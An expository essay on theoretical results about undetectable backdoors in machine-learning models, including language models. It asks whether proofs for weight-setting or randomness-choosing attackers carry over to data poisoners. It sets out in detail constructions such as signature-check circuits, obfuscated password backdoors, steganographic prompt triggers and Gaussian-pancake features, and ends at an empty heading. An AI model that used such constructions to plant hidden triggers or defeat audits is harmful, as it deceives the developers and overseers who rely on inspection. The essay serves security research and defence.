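# Does an attacker who controls only training data count as the adversary in backdoor impossibility proofs?

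## Backdoors, training and what an impossibility proof claims

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger; on other inputs, the model acts normally. The trigger may be a single word, a small patch in the corner of an image, or even a style of writing. Attackers can plant backdoors by corrupting the training data or by tampering with the model itself. Most research is experimental, with researchers proposing defences against known attacks and then finding new attacks that evade them. A smaller body of theoretical work offers proofs, several of which are discouraging for defenders. For example, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

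Suppose a company hires auditors to check a language model for backdoors before release. A contractor may have trained the model and handed over its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Or the company may have trained the model itself, with its own code and machines, on text from the public web that included pages published by a stranger. There are proofs about the contractor's case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that outsources a loan classifier to a dishonest provider. The provider keeps a secret key and can sell customers a tiny change to their applications that guarantees approval, for instance in the last digits of the requested sum. Whether the proofs also apply to the stranger depends on what the attacker can do in the proofs, and how much of that a person can do by writing web pages.

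### Training and the channels into it

Training is a procedure that takes data, an architecture and random numbers and returns weights. The architecture lays down how many nodes a neural network has and how they connect; a weight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, is the strength of one connection. At the start the weights are random. A loss function then measures how far the model's outputs lie from the labels, the desired answers attached to the training inputs, and gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. With $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss on the current batch of examples and $\eta$ for the step size, each step is

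$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t;\ \text{batch}_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes the other way. The random numbers determine the starting weights $\theta_0$ and usually the order in which examples enter the batches. A training example therefore influences the finished model essentially only by shifting the gradient in the steps where it appears.

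Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody has to label the text, because each token serves as the label for the tokens before it. Post-training then uses smaller datasets, such as sample answers and human judgements about which of two replies is better. The stranger's pages enter the training data during pretraining.

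NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. A data poisoner controls some or all of the training data and nothing else. The amount controlled is the poison budget, which some authors count in documents or tokens and others as a share of the corpus. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, uses a share, allowing the attacker to change at most $\varepsilon n$ of the $n$ examples.

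Every backdoor has a trigger rule, a function $V$ with $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger and $V(x)=0$ otherwise. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) calls this function the verifier. If the rule accepts only a single word, the defender can block that word. But a rule that accepts a style of writing has endlessly many triggers, so the attacker can make a new one each time the defender blocks one.

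For the backdoor to work, information about $V$ has to reach the model by some route, or channel.

| Channel | What the attacker controls | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The answers attached to training inputs | Poisoner |
| Training inputs | The examples themselves, which he may optimise for the purpose | Poisoner |
| Data order | The sequence in which training takes the examples | Whoever shuffles the data |
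| Random numbers | The starting weights and other random draws, with prescribed data and code | Randomness attacker |
| Weights | The finished numbers, or the function that the model computes | Weight-setting attacker |
| Something supplied at use | A secret in the input, or an outside service that the model consults | Whoever supplies it |

Most of this inventory is Kaneko's. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues add the order of the data, which they class with the randomness of training, and they remark that reordering alone may make a model perform much worse. NIST lists control of the source code, such as the random number generator, separately from control of the training data. It also treats control over labels as a separate power, since in a "clean-label" attack the attacker inserts inputs but cannot choose their labels. The distinction between inputs and labels hardly applies to pretraining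 on web text, because whoever writes a page writes every token of it, and so writes both together. That person lacks the other powers in the table, because the company shuffles the data, draws the random numbers and runs the code.

### The form of an impossibility proof

A theorem about undetectable backdoors fixes a set $\mathcal{A}$ of permitted attackers and asserts that some attack in the set defeats every efficient detector. Write $M_A$ for the model that attack $A$ produces, $M$ for a clean model, and $T$ for a test that outputs 1 when it classes a model as backdoored. The claim is that there is an $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$ such that, for every efficient $T$,

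$$\bigl|\Pr[T(M_A)=1]-\Pr[T(M)=1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

"Efficient" means that $T$'s running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter $n$, which sets the size of the keys and of the problem. The bound $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. When the inequality holds for every efficient $T$, the two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable. They may still differ greatly, but no feasible computation reveals the difference. The definition concerns growth as $n$ increases, so it does not determine how long it would take to test a particular model.

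A theorem that defence is possible reverses the quantifiers of an impossibility proof, stating that there is a detector that succeeds against every attacker in $\mathcal{A}$. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) make this explicit in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, where the "adversary" in the definition is shorthand for "for all" rather than a particular program.

The contractor, who sets the weights, can imitate the stranger, who only poisons the training data. He can write the same pages, run the company's training procedure on them at home and deliver the resulting weights. Every attack open to a poisoner is therefore open to a contractor. If someone proved that poisoners can hide a backdoor from every efficient test of the weights, the same would hold for contractors, and a test of the weights that caught every contractor would also catch every poisoner. Neither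 inference holds in reverse. An impossibility proof about contractors exhibits one attack, and if that attack needs a step the poisoner cannot take, such as writing a chosen value into a chosen weight, nothing follows about the poisoner. He may or may not have another attack that works as well. The randomness attacker and the poisoner cannot in general imitate each other, because the randomness attacker chooses the random numbers but keeps the prescribed data, while the poisoner chooses data but not the random numbers.

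Small changes in what the attacker is allowed to do can decide the result. Christiano and colleagues study a defender who must recognise a trigger when it arrives. If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, this defender could in general do no better than guess, because the attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and choose an input on which they differ. They therefore require the attack to work for a randomly drawn trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post to the paper, says that an unconstrained attacker always wins, but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The post mentions a possible variant in which the attacker alters a fraction of the dataset, as a data poisoner does. The paper's theorems let the attacker modify the model freely, and its introduction contrasts this with earlier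 theory about poisoned data.

Goldwasser and colleagues also note that their definition allows an attacker to use poisoned data, but that existing "spectral" defences, which look for statistical traces of the poison, suggest such a backdoor would likely be detectable. This is a conjecture from experiments with one family of defences, and the results are mixed. NIST cites work in which spectral methods failed against clean-label poisoning of malware classifiers. The remark therefore gives a reason to doubt that the proofs extend to attackers who only poison data, but it doesn't rule that out.

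### What a defender may be trying to do

The word "defence" covers several tasks, and a proof that one of them is impossible can leave the others open.

An auditor who has only the model may want to know whether it contains a backdoor at all. If no efficient test that merely queries the model can tell it from a clean one, the backdoor has black-box undetectability. If the test may also read every weight and still fails, it has white-box undetectability, which is much the stronger property. (In these definitions the two terms describe what the detector can see. Elsewhere in the security literature, and in NIST's taxonomy, they describe what the attacker knows.)

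Reconstructing a trigger rule requires more than finding one trigger. An auditor might find an input that sets off the bad behaviour and still not know which other inputs would do the same. For reconstruction, the defender must recover the rule well enough to classify fresh inputs, which means producing a function $V'$ with $\Pr[V'(x)\neq V(x)]\le\varepsilon$ when $x$ comes from the relevant distribution. Kaneko argues that this is the defence that matters when a rule admits unlimited triggers, and he restricts his theorem to it.

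A defender can also flag triggers at run time, judging each input as it arrives. Christiano and colleagues call the possibility of doing this defendability. It can succeed where inspection of the model alone fails, because the defender has the suspicious input as well as the model. A defender may also try to remove the behaviour without identifying the rule. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages the model's outputs over randomly perturbed copies of the input. Under certain smoothness conditions, it disables any backdoor whose triggers lie close to ordinary inputs. But the defender has to know roughly how close, and an attacker who knows the size of the perturbation can design triggers that change the input by more.

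Practical defences span these tasks. NIST's main categories are training-data cleaning, trigger reconstruction, and inspection and repair of the trained model. The company can attempt all of these in the second story, but in the first it may have no training data to clean, or only data that the contractor chose to show.

### Signatures and learnable rules

Many of the proofs use digital signatures, a tool from cryptography. A signature scheme generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The holder of the signing key can compute a signature $\sigma$ for any message $m$, and anyone with the verification key can check whether a pair $(m,\sigma)$ is valid. A scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can, in polynomial time, produce a new valid pair with more than negligible probability, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their choice. Secure schemes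 exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

An attacker who uses signatures can aim for non-replicability, which means that seeing some triggers does not help anyone without the key to make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues define it by comparing two people who lack the key. One has only the model, and the other can also ask for triggers made from inputs of his choice. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second person is at most negligibly better at producing a new trigger. When the trigger is a valid signature, a new trigger would be a forgery, so the property follows from the security of the signature scheme. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) repeats this argument.

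Non-replicability and undetectability are independent, as two constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate. In one, the model contains a signature check that queries do not expose. Someone who reads the weights may well find it and obtain the verification key, which would let them tell triggers from other inputs but not make one. In the other, the attacker tampers only with random numbers and the backdoor is white-box undetectable, but anyone who compares a single trigger with the input it was made from can recover the key.

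Reconstructing a trigger rule is a problem in learning theory. In the standard model, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner receives random inputs $x$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and their labels $f(x)$, where $f$ is an unknown member of a known class $\mathcal{F}$. The class is efficiently learnable if some algorithm, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ and every $\mathcal{D}$, runs in time polynomial in the input size, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, outputs a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. If $f$ is a trigger rule and the labels mark which inputs are triggers, learning $f$ means reconstructing that rule.

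The number of examples a learner needs depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules on a line of the form "everything to the right of $t$ is a trigger" have VC dimension 1. They can label a single point either way, but with two points they can't mark the left one as a trigger and the right one as harmless. For a class of VC dimension $d$, a learner needs about $d/\varepsilon$ examples in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly comparable to its number of parameters, so the bound is very loose for large models.

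The VC dimension bounds how many examples a learner needs but not how much computing time, and some cryptographic rules can be learned from few examples only with infeasible computation. Suppose each rule in a family corresponds to a 256-bit secret key. The family has at most $2^{256}$ members, so it cannot label more than 256 points in every possible way. By the standard bound for finite classes, $(\ln|\mathcal{F}|+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, a learner with unlimited time could reach 90 per cent accuracy with 99 per cent confidence from about 1,800 labelled examples. But if the family is pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the labels from coin flips, then no efficient learner can predict the label of a fresh input noticeably better than chance, however many examples it reads. An attacker who sets the weights and knows the key can write such a rule into a network directly,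 whereas a poisoner has to get gradient descent to learn it from the data.

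## Attackers who write the weights or choose the function

A contractor who delivers finished weights can put any efficient computation into them. In the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, for example, the attacker leaves a finished classifier unchanged and adds a second computation that checks each input for a secret. The method works on any classifier, and the attacker does not need the training data.

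### A signature check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a version that uses no cryptography. The attacker splits the coordinates of the input into $n$ groups and picks a secret string $v$ of $n$ bits. For each group, the added part of the network computes whether the number of non-negative coordinates is odd or even, and the check passes only if all $n$ answers match $v$. For any given input, a randomly chosen $v$ matches with probability $2^{-n}$, so ordinary inputs almost never pass. But someone who knows $v$ can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate in each group. A selector outputs the classifier's answer if the check fails and the sign of one reserved coordinate if it passes, so the attacker also chooses the answer.

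This version has two faults. Anyone who reads the network can find $v$, and anyone who collects enough triggers can work out how to make more. Digital signatures repair the second fault. The model $\tilde h$ now reads its input as three parts: the content $w$, one bit $y$ for the output that the attacker wants, and a string $\sigma$ as long as a signature. With $h$ for the original classifier and $vk$ for the verification key,

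$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk,(w,y),\sigma)=\text{accept},\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To turn an input into a trigger, the attacker sets $y$, signs the pair $(w,y)$ with his secret key and replaces $\sigma$ with the signature. If signatures are $n$ bits long, he changes at most $n+1$ bits. The input therefore has to be longer than $n+1$ bits, and to hide the change it has to contain $n+1$ bits that nobody looks at closely.

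The two models $h$ and $\tilde h$ agree on every input that lacks a valid signature. To find an input on which they differ, an auditor would have to forge a valid signature, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. Even an auditor who reads all the weights cannot find such an input, because the weights contain the verification key but not the signing key.

The same security does not prove non-replicability by itself, because valid signatures may not be the only way to change the output. Even without a backdoor, a small change to some inputs may make the original classifier put them in the wrong class, and someone who has bought many triggers might exploit this weakness to produce a new one. The purchases would then be unnecessary, because a person with only the model could have generated his own pair of keys, put his own verification key into the network, made as many triggers as he liked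 and found the same weakness.

The added circuit can be shallow. A neural network can evaluate any circuit of logical gates using no more layers than the circuit has. Goldwasser and colleagues fit the verification into four layers for signatures based on lattice problems, a family of geometric problems that underlies much of post-quantum cryptography. Adding this circuit to a classifier with more than four layers would not make the classifier deeper.

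An inspector may still see the check, because nothing disguises its block of exact logical operations or the selector that lets it override the output. The lattice version looks more like a trained network, but Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that it is indistinguishable from one. Cryptographic obfuscation does not directly solve the problem either. If two programs have the same size and behavior, an indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites them so that no efficient test can tell the results apart, but it does not make a program look like the product of ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

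A company that suspects a backdoor might skip inspection and train the delivered model a little further on its own data. This will often fail against the signature check. The check rejects every input that the company can find, and if its last node gives a constant output on rejected inputs, the gradient for all the weights inside it is zero, so retraining never changes them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general result by placing three copies of a network side by side and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly cannot change the vote, so the gradient is zero for every loss function and gradient descent leaves the whole network unchanged. The company would almost certainly notice this extreme version, since it would see three identical copies and a model that does not learn. The signature check, by contrast, freezes only its own part of the network.

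### The game of recognising a trigger

Christiano and colleagues study a defender who has a suspicious input, unlike the auditor of the signature construction, who has to judge a model without one. The functions in their game map $n$-bit strings to 0 or 1 and belong to a known class $\mathcal{F}$.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and an original function $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$.
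2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ and may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and must accept or reject. The defender has the full description of the function and can draw random inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ to try it on.

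The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with at least that probability whatever the attacker does.

The result depends on the attacker committing to $f$ before he learns the trigger $x^*$. Suppose the class consists of functions that output 1 on exactly one string. If the attacker could see $x^*$ first, he could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 only on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only on some other random string. In both cases the defender would see a function that singles out one string, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess. The attacker would win by removing an unusual feature from the original function, without inserting anything. This class has VC dimension 1, so hardly any class would be defendable if the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing $x^*$.

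With the order fixed, Christiano and colleagues determine how well a defender with unlimited computing time can do. The best achievable confidence is

$$\max\Bigl(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\bigl(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". Their proof supplies the constants. With $d$ for the VC dimension, the best confidence lies between $1-15d\varepsilon$ and $1-(d-1)\varepsilon/2$, and it never falls below one half, because the defender can always toss a coin.

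For a class with $d=100$ and a backdoor that changes at most one input in 100,000, the defender can win with probability at least 98.5 per cent, and no method can guarantee more than about 99.95 per cent. If the attacker may change one input in 100, no method can guarantee more than 50.5 per cent.

The defender achieves the lower figure by relearning the function and checking whether the new version agrees with the received one on the suspicious input. In the example, the defender draws about 20,000 random inputs, labels them with the received function, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. Since the backdoored function departs from the original on at most one input in 100,000, the sample misses every departure with a probability of at least 80 per cent. The prediction then depends only on the original function's values. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that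 there is a predictor that errs with probability at most $d$ divided by roughly the sample size, here 0.5 per cent. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the majority contradicts the received function's answer. The ways the vote can go wrong add up to a failure rate of 1.5 per cent.

The upper figure comes from an attack in which the attacker picks 100 points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. He gives 99 of them probability $\varepsilon$ each and puts the remaining probability on the last point. He labels the 99 points at random and later flips the label of whichever one turns out to be the trigger. A random labelling with one label flipped is still random, so the defender learns nothing from it. The defender can do better than guessing only when the draw lands on the last point, where the attacker has changed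 nothing.

These guarantees are weak for large networks. If a network with a billion weights has a VC dimension of about a billion, the 98.5 per cent guarantee applies only to backdoors that affect one input in a trillion. But a defender may do much better on a particular network, because the theorem assumes that the attacker chooses the worst distribution and the worst function in the class.

The predictor of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth also takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead, and the rest of the method runs in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues conclude that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than one divided by a certain polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$.

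Christiano and colleagues use decision trees to show that defence can be easier than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and returns the answer stored at the leaf it reaches. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random and the tree has polynomially many leaves. If the original and backdoored trees disagree at $x^*$, they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same pair of leaves. They may disagree on only a few inputs, so $x^*$ must reach a deep leaf in at least one of the trees. The attacker fixed the original tree before $x^*$ was drawn, and a random input seldom reaches a deep leaf in that tree, so the deep leaf is probably in the backdoored one. The defender therefore follows the suspicious input down the tree and rejects it if the path is long. This takes no more time than using the tree once, whereas every learner needs many examples.

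For richer classes, the attacker can use cryptography to regain the advantage. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, assuming one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. The attacker's original function $f$ is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key $K$. Once he knows the trigger $x^*$, he "punctures" the key at that input. The punctured key still computes the function everywhere else, but the correct value at $x^*$ looks like a random bit to anyone who holds only that key. The backdoored function $f^*$ is an obfuscated program that returns a fixed, wrong answer at $x^*$ and uses the punctured key on all other inputs.

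The defender cannot tell the two programs apart because each is hard to distinguish from a third, which uses the punctured key and contains the correct answer for $x^*$. This third program computes the same function as $f$, so the obfuscator hides the difference between them. It differs from $f^*$ only in the answer stored for $x^*$, and nobody with the punctured key alone can tell the correct answer from the wrong one. No efficient defender can therefore do better than random guessing by more than a negligible margin. This limit is purely computational, because the earlier theorem implies that a defender with unlimited time would almost always win when the attacker has changed only one input in $2^n$.

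The clean function in this proof is an obfuscated program. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in some looser sense. They also note that a defender who knew the original key $K$ could easily catch the trigger by computing the correct answer and comparing it with the function's output.

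### Changing what counts as a clean model

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, hide a signature check from anyone who reads the weights by assuming that honest suppliers also obfuscate their models. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", a supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, applies an indistinguishability obfuscator and converts the result back into a network. They justify this as a way to protect trade secrets and private training data. A dishonest supplier follows the same steps but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

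His backdoor treats the high-order bits of the input as a message and the low-order bits as a password $p$ and a signature. The circuit gives the attacker control if the signature is valid for the message and $G(p)=G(s^*)$, where $s^*$ is a secret seed. $G$ is a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches $\lambda$ random bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.

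The circuit stores the value $G(s^*)$ but not the seed, and no efficient test can distinguish this value from a random string. If it were a random string, almost certainly no password would match it, because the generator can produce at most $2^{\lambda}$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings. The backdoor could then never activate, so the circuit would compute the same function as the clean one, and the obfuscator would hide the remaining differences. An auditor who could tell the backdoored network from the clean one would therefore have broken either the generator or the obfuscator. The signature keeps the backdoor from being replicable, since with a password alone, anyone who saw it once could reuse it on other inputs.

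Kalavasis and colleagues use this construction to obtain both white-box undetectability and non-replicability for any training procedure that ends with obfuscation. They do not claim that the backdoored network resembles an unobfuscated one. A company that expected an ordinary network would have reason to question an obfuscated one.

They extend the method to language models. Text has no low-order bits to overwrite, so they also assume a steganographic function, which hides a binary message in a prompt and can recover it. They give only a simple illustration of such a function. This version drops the signature, and they leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

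In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker who builds a cryptographic circuit directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. The attack does not rely on obfuscated clean models. They aim to ensure that a defender who has all the weights still cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar property for their signature check, and the property requires no comparison with a clean model. Draguns and colleagues accept that their backdoors are not completely undetectable to someone who examines the weights.

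An attack on ordinary image classifiers appeared in May 2026. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, consider an attacker who downloads a classifier that someone else has trained honestly, edits its weights and passes it on. He leaves alone the part that turns an image into a list of features and alters only the fully connected layers after it. In these layers, each column of the weight matrix determines the input of one node. For each layer the attacker has a secret direction $s$ in which only a few coordinates differ from zero, at most about $\sqrt{d}$ of $d$. To each column $w$ that he selects, he adds dense random noise $\eta$ and a random multiple $\xi$ of the secret direction:

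$$\tilde w = w+\eta+\xi s.$$

The attacker optimises a small change to the image, called the trigger, to shift the features along the first secret direction. The altered columns amplify this shift and pass it from layer to layer until it raises the score of the attacker's target class. Ordinary images have little component along $s$, so their scores should change little.

Finding the secret direction amid the noise is a case of the statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which here means deciding whether high-dimensional Gaussian data vary slightly more along one unknown sparse direction than along the others. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when the extra variation is small enough. The evidence is a reduction from the planted clique problem, the problem of finding a hidden group of fully interconnected nodes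 in a random graph. Choudhary and colleagues claim white-box undetectability on this basis, but in a weaker form than Goldwasser and colleagues define. Their version requires the detector's advantage over guessing to tend to zero as the layers grow wider, but not to shrink faster than the inverse of every polynomial.

Choudhary and colleagues also use an unusual clean model. Nobody knows the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so they compare the backdoored network with a copy of the original with only the noise $\eta$ added. They argue that if the original classifier decides by a sufficient margin, the noisy copy gives the same answer as the original on every input. Any sound detector must therefore classify the copy as clean, and will then also miss the backdoor. This argument is convincing if "clean" refers only to behaviour. But a company that had reason to expect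 weights without added noise could reject both networks, provided it could recognise the noise and was willing to reject some harmless models.

Choudhary and colleagues also tried the attack on three architectures and three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it succeeded in more than 93 per cent of attempts, and accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three published detectors achieved a mean advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing. The loss of accuracy weakens the result somewhat, because the noisy copy is supposed to lose none. Someone who knew how well the original classifier performed could take a drop of several points as a warning.

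### Where each construction fails if the attacker has only data

The stranger who writes web pages can supply training examples, but the company's own training run determines how they change the weights. One of the attacks above might still work under this restriction. Christiano and colleagues' limit on the confidence of a defender with unlimited time relies on an attacker who flips the function's output on a single input, and one mislabelled example might do that if the network memorises it. Their voting defence comes from research on poisoned data, where Hanneke and colleagues had used a similar argument. A poisoner would still have less freedom than the attacker in the game, who also chooses the original function and the distribution of inputs.

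For a poisoner, the signature construction fails at the step where the attacker installs the signature check. He has the signing key, so he can publish any number of correctly signed examples with the output he wants, and wrongly signed ones with the normal output. Gradient descent would then have to turn these examples into a circuit that verifies signatures. The scheme's security does not rule this out, because it makes signatures hard to forge without making them hard to check. But the network could instead memorise the signed examples, in which case new triggers would do nothing. It could also learn to react to anything that resembles a signature, and then an auditor could set off the backdoor with made-up strings. The zero gradients that protect a finished check from retraining would also make it harder to build one, since they would give gradient descent no direction to follow. Kaneko's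 theorem on poisoned labels addresses this problem. The circuits of Draguns and colleagues fail at the same step, because the attacker has to place them in the weights himself.

In the construction of Kalavasis and colleagues, the attacker acts after training has finished, when a poisoner has no further role. A poisoner would have to get the network to learn the password and signature check from examples. The company would also have the unobfuscated network and could inspect it before obfuscating it. A poisoner would face the same difficulty with the punctured function of Christiano and colleagues, since training would have to output an obfuscated program. A poisoner who used an example to teach the network a wrong answer for $x^*$ would also leave that example in the corpus. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender with access to the training process, including the dataset, may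 be able to detect a trigger despite obfuscation.

A poisoner could probably reproduce the behaviour that Choudhary and colleagues plant, because many data-poisoning attacks already tie a small change in an image to a chosen class, but he could not reproduce the conditions of their proof. The proof requires each altered column to contain independent Gaussian noise and a random multiple of a secret direction, in proportions that the attacker sets. Gradient descent instead produces changes that depend on the data, the existing weights and one another. Choudhary and colleagues also cite work in which poisoning left separable traces in a network's internal representations. A poisoned classifier might still evade a particular detector, but the hardness of sparse PCA would no longer be a reason to expect it to evade all of them.

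## Attackers who choose only the randomness of training

A company that distrusts its contractor could prescribe the architecture, training code and data, leaving the contractor to supply only computing power and the random numbers used in training. He could no longer write a signature check into the weights, because the prescribed procedure would have to produce every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for one family of simple networks, he can still plant a white-box undetectable backdoor. Like the stranger who writes web pages, he has to work through a training run whose code he cannot change.

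### Random features with a hidden direction

The networks use random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. Such a network has one hidden layer of $m$ nodes. Each node computes a cosine, and the network adds up the cosines with weights $w_i$ and returns the sign of the total:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

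The inner product $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Training begins by drawing every coordinate of $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. These numbers stay fixed, and only the output weights $w_i$ depend on the data. The company may fit the output weights by any method, including methods designed to resist small malicious changes to the input.

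The attacker picks a secret vector $s$ as his key and draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution. The $g_i$ still look Gaussian, but the inner product of each $g_i$ with $s$ is extremely close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. He runs the rest of the training honestly. He adds $s$ to an input to turn it into a trigger.

A cosine of the form $\cos(2\pi t)$ repeats when $t$ grows by a whole number and changes sign when $t$ grows by one half. Adding the key raises $t$ by a whole number plus one half, so

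$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+s\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\approx-\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr).$$

For example, take the input $x=(0.2,\,0.1)$, the key $s=(1,\,2)$ and a feature with $g=(0.7,\,0.9)$ and $b=0.12$. The inner product of $g$ and $s$ is $0.7+1.8=2.5$. For the original input, $t=0.14+0.09+0.12=0.35$, and the cosine is about −0.59. For the trigger $(1.2,\,2.1)$, $t=0.84+1.89+0.12=2.85$, and the cosine is about +0.59. Every other feature flips in the same way, so the weighted sum changes sign whatever the weights are, and the network gives the opposite answer. In a clean network, the same shift would move each cosine by a different amount. With $g=(0.7,\,0.6)$ and the same $b$, the cosine would go from −0.43 to 0.19.

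Because the planted inner products are only close to half-integers, the flip is slightly inexact. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the trained network never classifies an input by a vanishingly small margin. The attacker can also choose a sparse key, which might alter only 100 of a million input coordinates. The secret pattern then occupies only those 100 dimensions, and the hardness of the detector's problem depends on that smaller number.

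### Why the planted weights look random

To find the backdoor in the weights, an auditor would have to tell whether the vectors $g_i$ come from an ordinary Gaussian distribution or from the planted one. The planted vectors lie on thin parallel sheets perpendicular to the key, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The sheets are so close together that they are hard to find without knowing the key's direction, though anyone who knew it would notice them at once. If the key alters 400 coordinates, its length in this construction is 40, and the sheets are one fortieth of a standard deviation apart. The vectors vary almost as much along the key as in any other direction, so there is little for spectral defences to detect, since they rely on directions of unusual variation.

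The evidence that no other efficient method would do better comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs $(y,z)$, in which $y$ is a Gaussian vector. Either every $z$ is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, or there is a secret $s$ such that

$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor and $e$ a small random error. The task is to tell which. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that this is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Keeping only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to one half produces the planted distribution, and Goldwasser and colleagues adapt the hardness proof to it.

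Training does not reveal which distribution the random numbers came from. Suppose an auditor had an efficient test that distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones. Someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could use them as the $g_i$, fit the output weights to the company's data and apply the auditor's test to the finished network. The result would show which distribution the vectors came from, which cryptographers believe is infeasible to determine. The training procedure only has to be efficient, and the argument holds even if the auditor has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

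### What the key is worth

An attacker who uses this backdoor reveals its key with the first trigger. The difference between the trigger and the original input is $s$, and adding $s$ to any other input also activates the backdoor. A signature backdoor does not have this weakness.

The key may also give its holder little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model) than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the backdoor is less valuable to its owner.

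Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second version for ReLU nodes, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. This network averages its nodes and gives a positive answer if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only part the data determine. The attacker draws the weight vectors with extra variance along a secret sparse direction, which makes finding that direction a case of sparse PCA. Choudhary and colleagues later used the same problem as the basis for their attack on finished classifiers. Adding a multiple of the secret direction to an input raises the average, so it can turn a negative answer into a positive one but not the reverse.

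A calculation suggests that this key, too, is less useful than it first appears. For inputs of length 1, the average is about 0.40. If the variance along the secret direction is twice the normal value and the attacker adds three times the secret direction, the average rises to about 1.74. But the same addition would raise a clean network's average to about 1.26, because ReLU nodes respond more strongly to longer inputs.

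### A planted first layer in a deep network

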